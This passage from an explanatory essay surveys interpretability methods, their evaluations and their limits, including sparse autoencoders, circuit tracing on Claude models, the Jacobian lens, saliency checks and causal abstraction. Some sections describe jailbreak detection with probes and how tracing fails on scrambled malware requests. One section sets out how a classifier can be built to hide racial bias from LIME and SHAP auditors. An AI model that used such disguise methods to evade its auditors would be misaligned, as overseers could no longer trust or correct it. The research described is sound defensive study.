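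The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore put a lot of information into these directions. But when the researchers required a cosine of 0.95 to the starting point, which limits the overlap with a real feature to about 0.31, the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. The usual tests are evidently too easy to pass. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, for example, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

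In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the language model's weights with random numbers. They did this for Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, then had to use each label to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a passage.

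For the larger models, the labels were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. In a control where every occurrence of a token received new random numbers, accuracy was close to chance. This suggests that the readable features in random models came from the words in the input rather than from anything the network had learned. A random network still responds consistently each time the word "bank" appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "bank" and a labeller can describe it correctly.

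Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in random models, where features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Their results undermine the use of accurate labels as evidence that a model has learned concepts, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained models lack such concepts.

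### Comparisons with simple probes

We can also judge the features by whether they help with a practical task. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and compares it with a threshold. If autoencoder features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on the activations themselves.

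Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on the front page. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods on one set of examples and measured its performance on another. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, these were chosen for 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding them gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did better than autoencoder probes when some training labels were wrong and when the test text differed from the training text, such as when it was in another language.

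In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They also warned that better reconstruction may not make autoencoders more useful.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only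 about half the gap.

They also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent. The team gave autoencoder research lower priority but still considered the method useful for exploration. For example, it had helped them notice that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets.

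Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these probing experiments do not test whether autoencoders decompose activations correctly. He argued that even with a perfect list of features, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalize better to new data. He is right that it is an extra assumption to expect correct features to produce better probes. The model's concept may also differ slightly from "harmful intent" as the researchers defined it, in which case an accurate feature would make a worse classifier. A member of the DeepMind team replied that their decision was based on several failed applications and known defects, and that the size of the gap still suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

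Marks thought a fairer test would let someone read the labels and remove irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues did something close to this. One of their probes had to detect the phrase "living room", but its eight features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and the researchers kept only the top one. On text that differed from the training data, the gains over the original autoencoder probe were small. The chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one rose by 2.4 percentage points, and by 5.2 points when they used the same procedure on another task.

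Marks's preferred example was a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender to do so. He and his colleagues found the features related to gender and removed them, without needing examples labelled by gender. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. He still expected the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

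### Whether the model uses the same features

A feature can have an accurate label without having a predictable effect. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and measured how each removal changed Gemma-2-2B's scores for possible next tokens. If a feature controlled only how strongly one concept was expressed, removing it should always shift these scores in roughly the same direction, but few features behaved this way.

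Some variation in a feature's effects is reasonable. A feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text has a consistent function, but removing it will affect "apple" in one context and "chair" in another. Hoang and colleagues found that the effects of features linked to copying and rule-following were mostly scattered, while those of features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, were more regular but still usually involved several directions. To edit a city's country, the selection procedure chose 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in one autoencoder and 2,828 in another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one feature per concept.

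Autoencoder features are not always better than neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chaudhary and Geiger found that neurons separated geographical facts better than autoencoder features did. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, part of the problem autoencoders were supposed to solve may not exist.

Despite these objections, the evidence counts against the claim that a large language model contains nothing people can recognise. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in forms absent from the autoencoder's training data, and changing the feature altered the model's answers accordingly. Even the DeepMind results count against the claim, because a simple weighted sum of activations identified harmful requests in jailbreaks it had not been trained on.

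But even if researchers can recognise a direction and use it to influence the output, the model may not ordinarily compute with that direction as a unit. It could be a common combination of two features, like (0.6, 0.8) in the example, or one of many directions that the model uses together. To find out, researchers have to trace how features affect one another from layer to layer.

The lists are also incomplete, and it is hard to know what is missing. In the experiments with artificial activations, autoencoders mostly missed rare features. This seriously limits their use for ruling out dangerous behaviour, which may depend on features that almost never appear in ordinary text.

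## Tracing a computation inside a language model

A list of features shows what a model can represent, but not how it gets from a question to an answer.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Patching is the basic tool for tracing a computation. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations from the Colosseum run. She then runs the Louvre prompt again, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activations carried the information about the landmark. Unlike ablation, which can show that a part matters, patching also shows what the part contributes, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

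Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching in 2022 to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification. They examined the model's attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Most of the computation took place in 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct the final group's attention away from "John", and the final group copies the remaining name. When the researchers ablated heads in the final group, backup heads that had contributed little took over, so ablation alone would have understated the group's importance.

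A successful patch can also mean very little. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a model's full state just before a word must contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word, so replacing the state will change the word. In an exploratory test on models that write out their reasoning, such swaps often changed the answer the model was about to mention, but they changed its eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper's main intervention failed a check that the researchers had set in advance, so they drew no causal conclusion from it. A convincing test has to change something narrower than the whole state, preferably well before the answer.

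### Building a readable stand-in

Attention heads are large components that do many jobs, and Wang and colleagues had to work out each group's role by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that works with features and can produce a draft circuit for any prompt. Anthropic researchers developed the method and applied it to one of the company's commercial models.

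A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process the information at each position. Both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the input to a layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can do the layer's job:

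a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature values, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's neurons. E and D are tables of weights, and training again favours accurate predictions that use few active features. The second line lets a feature in one layer contribute to every later layer, which shortens the chains of features a reader has to follow.

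The replacement model is the original model with its neurons swapped for these features. It doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between each layer's real output and the predicted one. They also copy the original's attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

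From the corrected version, a program computes an attribution graph. The researcher supplies a prompt and the output token she wants to explain. The program returns a network of nodes, which are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the value of s and w(s→t) is the weight between them on that prompt. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 from a feature for naming capitals, and −0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 3, and the reader can see that two thirds of that came from Texas.

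Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Automatic pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers then label features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the same features in it.

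### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It could have done this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by memorising the ending of a similar sentence during training.

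The graph contained both a route from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct one. On the route through Texas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group and the Texas features together activated features for saying "Austin".

After labeling and grouping the features, the researchers inhibited one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but had little effect on the group for naming capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the group for naming capitals but had little effect on the Texas group. When the researchers inhibited the group for naming capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital.

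In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it referred to California.

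The evidence has some weaknesses. The California features might promote "Sacramento" directly, without a step that combines the state with the request for its capital, although the inhibition tests suggest that the request also matters. The researchers often set features to values they would not normally have, and swapping in a place that isn't an American state sometimes required a stronger intervention. Their procedure also holds the early layers fixed, which guarantees that features in those layers agree with the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output, which this problem does not affect.

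### Rhymes, sums and opposites

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but it sometimes plans a rhyme before starting the line. After a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the features.

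The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, the result of keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the graph showed.

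The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 plus 1959, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than another arithmetic problem would have been, because the effect expected from the feature's label appeared in a very different kind of text.

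The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation from opposite to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", and the language of the answer. Features found in an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese.

### How often tracing fails

These examples are successes that the researchers selected. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement model reproduced the original, mainly on a small 18-layer model that they used to develop the method:

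| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a satisfying account | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |
| Same most likely next token as the original, without error terms | 18-layer model | 50% |
| Error in reconstructing the neurons' output | 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Error in reconstructing the neurons' output | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |

The 50% figure comes from prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. That filter removed the easy cases, so the replacement model would probably do better on ordinary text.

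Error terms have no inputs in the graph, and nobody can interpret them. In one test, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious gap for safety because people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

Attention is a bigger problem. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed only that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many cases this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

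The graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question at all, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but millions of features are inactive on every prompt.

The replacement model may also compute the right values through steps that the original model doesn't use. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. If the original model uses the chain, the cross-layer version misrepresents the mechanism. When the researchers changed features in both the original and replacement models, the effects were similar in the next layer but increasingly different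 in later layers.

For a time, only Anthropic could check its results on its own models, but other groups have since taken up the method. In *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, Lin (2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. He also said that a free website could now draw and test graphs for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

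### Reading words the model has not said

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way to find intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

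Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a table of how much each number in h_final(t′) changes when each number in h_ℓ(t) changes slightly. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. Applying the output weights to the averaged table then gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table. The J-space is their name for the activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

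When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is strongly active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, so that values of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. They left everything outside those two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

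They repeated this on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This test is more systematic than the Dallas example, which was one of a selected set.

The study also addresses the worry that the California features simply contained "Sacramento". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer itself, which should not happen if the first swap worked only by changing the answer directly. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. Across 16 questions of this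 kind, about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active before the swap. It failed especially often for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

On longer calculations, the lens can show several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the direction for 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 about eight layers later (on the paper's 0–100 depth scale), and then the answer, 49.

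The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and much of what the model does bypasses it. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also hold the language in a form the swap did not reach, and use that form for writing. Suppressing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero in the strongest version of the test, but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions.

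The lens is most informative about the deliberate-looking steps between a question and an answer, and much less informative about everything else. It has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so an idea that takes several words is harder to find. A Hugging Face tutorial, *J-Space*, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, but the success rates above are Anthropic's own.

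### Editing who did what

The methods so far mostly identify which concepts are active, but a sentence also depends on how they fit together. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by simply adding up one direction for each word, it would represent "dogs chase cats" identically. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this by combining each word with its role:

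representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for a word, and rᵢ is a list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table. In the simplest case, the table has a row for each word and a column for each role. "Cats chase dogs" then gives a 1 where "cats" meets "subject" and another where "dogs" meets "object", while "dogs chase cats" gives a 1 where "dogs" meets "subject" and another where "cats" meets "object". W and b turn the sum of the tables into a list of the right length.

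The researchers fitted this equation to a network's activations, then replaced those activations with the equation's output and ran the rest of the network. The behaviour of the networks they tested, including seven large language models, changed little or not at all. They studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

They also edited the model's representations. After the model processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as though the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also correctly represented new combinations, such as sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the examples used to fit the equation included none.

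This result goes further than showing that a direction exists, because one short equation describes how a whole set of representations are related. But the researchers had to propose the roles, and they chose tasks where the roles are fairly clear. The equation also describes only how the model stores a sentence, not how later layers use it.

Edits of this kind can have the intended effect but also damage something else. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) describes attempts to change the roles of variables in code written by Google's Gemma models. The edits changed a variable's labelled role substantially more often than they both changed the role and left code that passed its tests.

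### The computations nobody has traced

Researchers can identify and test some steps in a large language model's reasoning, contrary to the claim that nobody can. The strongest evidence comes from the set of 50 two-step questions, because the researchers derived the directions from general text, chose the replacements at random and got the predicted answer in most trials on three commercial models. However, explaining one step is far from explaining the whole model. The swap failed in at least 30% of trials even on questions chosen because they have one known intermediate step, and most requests to language models have no such obvious structure.

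In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the general understanding of neural networks "primitive". They are optimistic that a theory of how networks learn will emerge, and argue that the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure every weight and activation. However, most of the critics who called networks opaque were referring to this complexity.

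Tracing also works much better for showing that a mechanism is present than that one is absent. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out. The model answered anyway, and they found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They could not conclude that the model had made the number up, because it might have used a computation that their method does not detect. Similarly, someone who wants to establish that a model has no hidden motive for an answer would have to rule out contributions from the error terms, the untraced attention patterns and the millions of inactive features.

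## Whether an explanation of a black box can be faithful

Error terms and untraced attention make an account of a model incomplete. Rudin argued in 2018 that any explanation of a black box has a worse defect, because it must be wrong somewhere. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation is a separate model whose job is to reproduce what the black box does.
2. If it reproduced everything, it would equal the black box. Nobody would then need the black box, which would have been interpretable all along.
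3. The explanation of a real black box is therefore inaccurate for some inputs.
4. Users do not know which inputs those are, so they cannot trust the explanation or, by extension, the black box.
5. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use a model that needs no separate explanation.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A judge who sees 200 such explanations will see about 20 wrong ones, with nothing to show which they are. The overall agreement rate also may not show where the explanation and the black box disagree. For example, Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules agreed with the network on almost all the training examples but rarely repeated its mistakes.

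The second step is close to a definition. Alexander and Mozer's rules for the MONKS problem described their network exactly, and anyone who has the rules can indeed throw the network away. Rudin would presumably reply that this network was never a black box, but then her argument cannot show that any particular network lacks an exact explanation. Her argument also moves between the standards of fidelity, which concerns only the model's outputs, and faithfulness, which concerns how the model reaches them.

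### Matching outputs for the wrong reasons

Rudin thought confusing these standards was a bigger problem than the 10% of errors. Suppose a model flags only defendants with more than three past offences. Of 50 defendants from group A, 45 have more than three, compared with 5 of 50 from group B. The rule "flag everyone in group A" agrees with the model on 45 defendants from each group, so its fidelity is 90%, although the model does not use group membership. Changing the group on a defendant's record reveals the difference, because it reverses the rule's output but not the model's.

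According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind about COMPAS. It built a linear model of the COMPAS risk scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with the other two variables. If risk scores fall steeply with age among young defendants and then level off, a straight line fits them badly, and race can account for some of the error if racial groups differ in age. ProPublica's model was therefore not evidence about how COMPAS works, although COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score that does not use race can affect groups unequally. Rudin suggested calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

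### What saliency maps failed to show

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the network's score for a class changes when that pixel changes slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

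Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, also changed. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use a network.

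Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the distinction between pixels that counted for and against the class was lost almost immediately, which someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

The experiment therefore discredits some saliency methods but not all. A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

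Passing this test is only a minimum, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. For example, if a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x is 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so x appears not to matter, yet setting x to 0 changes the output to 0. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that gradients measure tiny changes, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent.

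Rudin also objected that even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are, not what the network does with them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph were nearly identical. She criticised researchers for usually showing only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem.

### Hiding a racist classifier from LIME and SHAP

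LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a single prediction without opening the model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. It chooses g to minimise

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is the number of variables that g uses. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

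SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the model's variables. Suppose a model's average prediction is a 10% risk of arrest. Adding only a defendant's age raises it to 30%, adding only past offences raises it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 60%. Age contributes 20 points if SHAP adds it first and 40 if it adds it second, so its value is the average, 30. Past offences contribute 10 or 30, so their value is 20. The values always add up to the difference between the defendant's prediction and the average, here 50 points. A model usually can't run with a variable missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other records.

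Both methods therefore run the model on artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, realised that a dishonest company could exploit this. Adding random noise to a record can produce impossible values, such as 2.7 past offences, so a classifier can learn to recognise the artificial inputs. The researchers built a disguised model with two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

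The black box contains two classifiers, a biased one that uses only race or gender and a harmless one that uses an unrelated variable. A random forest decides which to apply. The biased classifier makes the decisions about real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless one.

| Data | What the biased classifier uses | Method | Real reason displaced from first place | Same decision as the biased classifier |
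|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS | Race | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Crime by community | Race | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Crime by community | Race | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| German credit | Gender | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the unrelated variable from 0 to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. When the harmless classifier used two unrelated variables instead of one, it displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The last column also shows that disguising the model from SHAP made it discriminate less often, because it sometimes classified real records as artificial.

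These results concern a company that sets out to deceive auditors who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They do not show that LIME and SHAP misdescribe models this badly when nobody has designed them to deceive. An auditor who could open the disguised model would find the switch, and researchers have worked on defences such as *SHLIME* (2025). But the weakness behind the attack is not limited to deceptive models, because any model's behaviour on impossible records may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones.

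Honest users can also draw conclusions that these methods don't support. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research. About 42.5% of the papers treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer. Even a perfect explanation of a model would not justify that, because the model may rely on a variable that merely correlates with the real cause. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, found that SHAP values also differed between equally good models, especially with fewer than 128 examples.

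### Leaving out detail without being wrong

The failures of these methods support Rudin's conclusion, but not her premise that a fully correct explanation must equal the model. The theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), proposed as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, gives a different standard. A description meets it if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

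One of their examples is a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three hidden neurons:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) ÷ 2

Given the inputs 7 and 4, the neurons have the values 3, 0 and 11, and the network outputs 7. One possible explanation is that the network checks which number is larger and passes it on. Another is that it adds the sum of the numbers to the gap between them, then halves the result. Both explanations predict the network's output for every input, so both have perfect fidelity.

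Patching separates them. On the inputs 2 and 9, y₁ and y₂ are 0 and 7. Copy these values into the run on 7 and 4, leaving y₃ at 11. If y₁ and y₂ held the message "the second number is larger", the output would become 4. If they held the gap, it would become (7 + 11) ÷ 2, or 9. The network's output is 9, so the explanation in terms of the gap is the faithful one. (Geiger and colleagues actually present the comparison as a valid simplification of this network, but it fails this test.)

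The successful explanation is incomplete because it omits that the network uses two neurons to represent the gap, so it does not cover an intervention on y₁ alone. It is still accurate within its scope, because it correctly predicts every experiment that copies y₁ and y₂ together from one run to another.

In a larger example, a network is given two pairs of shapes and has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious method is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and see whether the two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network with 24 hidden neurons by hand so that it would work this way. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 81³, or 531,441, ways to run one input while copying in the first pair's answer from a second input and the second pair's answer from a third. The three-step description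 correctly predicted the network's output every time.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on this task instead of setting its weights by hand. They could not tell from the weights how the network solved the task, but they could learn a rotation of its activations after which the same three steps described the network.

Rudin could answer that these descriptions cover everything the networks do, so people could use the descriptions instead. That is true of networks this small, but an explanation of a large model usually concerns one behaviour. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not replace the model, which also writes poems and code. It can be right about that computation without being a copy of the model, so her second step fails for explanations with a limited scope.

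Her worry that an explanation may be wrong in 10% of cases, with no sign of which ones, still applies. Anyone who offers an explanation should state which inputs and interventions it covers and how large its errors are. Geiger and colleagues measure how well an explanation matches a network with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the two give the same output. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" effectively tested the explanation "first identify the animal, then recall its number of legs" in this way.

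An average may not be the right measure for a court or a hospital, which might need a limit on the worst error. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that includes such a limit. They compare the change in the model's score for an output, Δ, with the change that the explanation predicts, Δ̂:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

If ξ is 0.1 and an explanation predicts that removing a word will lower the score by 2, the real drop must be between 1.9 and 2.1. Madsen and colleagues also require the altered input or activation to be of a kind the model was trained to handle. LIME and SHAP often violate this second requirement, which made the disguised classifier possible. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains models to meet this definition, so they have an interest in a standard that other methods fail. Still, both requirements are reasonable, and they apply equally to interpretability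 researchers who set a feature to ten times its normal maximum.

### Holding mechanistic explanations to this standard

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large models aim in practice for approximate causal abstraction. How good the approximation is depends partly on how they measure it. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's performance remains. A score of 100% means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

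*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the 26-head circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John scored differently on this test depending on how the ablation was done. Researchers ablated either whole components or only the connections between them, and replaced the original activations with either averages or values from other prompts. Some scores were above 100% or below 0%. Using values from other prompts gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Even the number of prompts in the average affected the scores.

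A circuit can score above 100% because some of the parts outside it may work against the correct answer. The different scores are compatible because they measure the effects of different interventions, such as removing a component entirely or cutting one of its connections. But a researcher who relied on another version of the test might have chosen a different circuit and inferred a different algorithm. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless it specifies the ablation method.

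The choice of text can also mislead researchers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences from one collection of texts often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron seemed to stand for something else in another collection. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections, according to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). Because a label based on one collection may be wrong for others, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using several. Some directions in BERT's activations kept their meaning across collections, so they did not conclude that the activations were meaningless.

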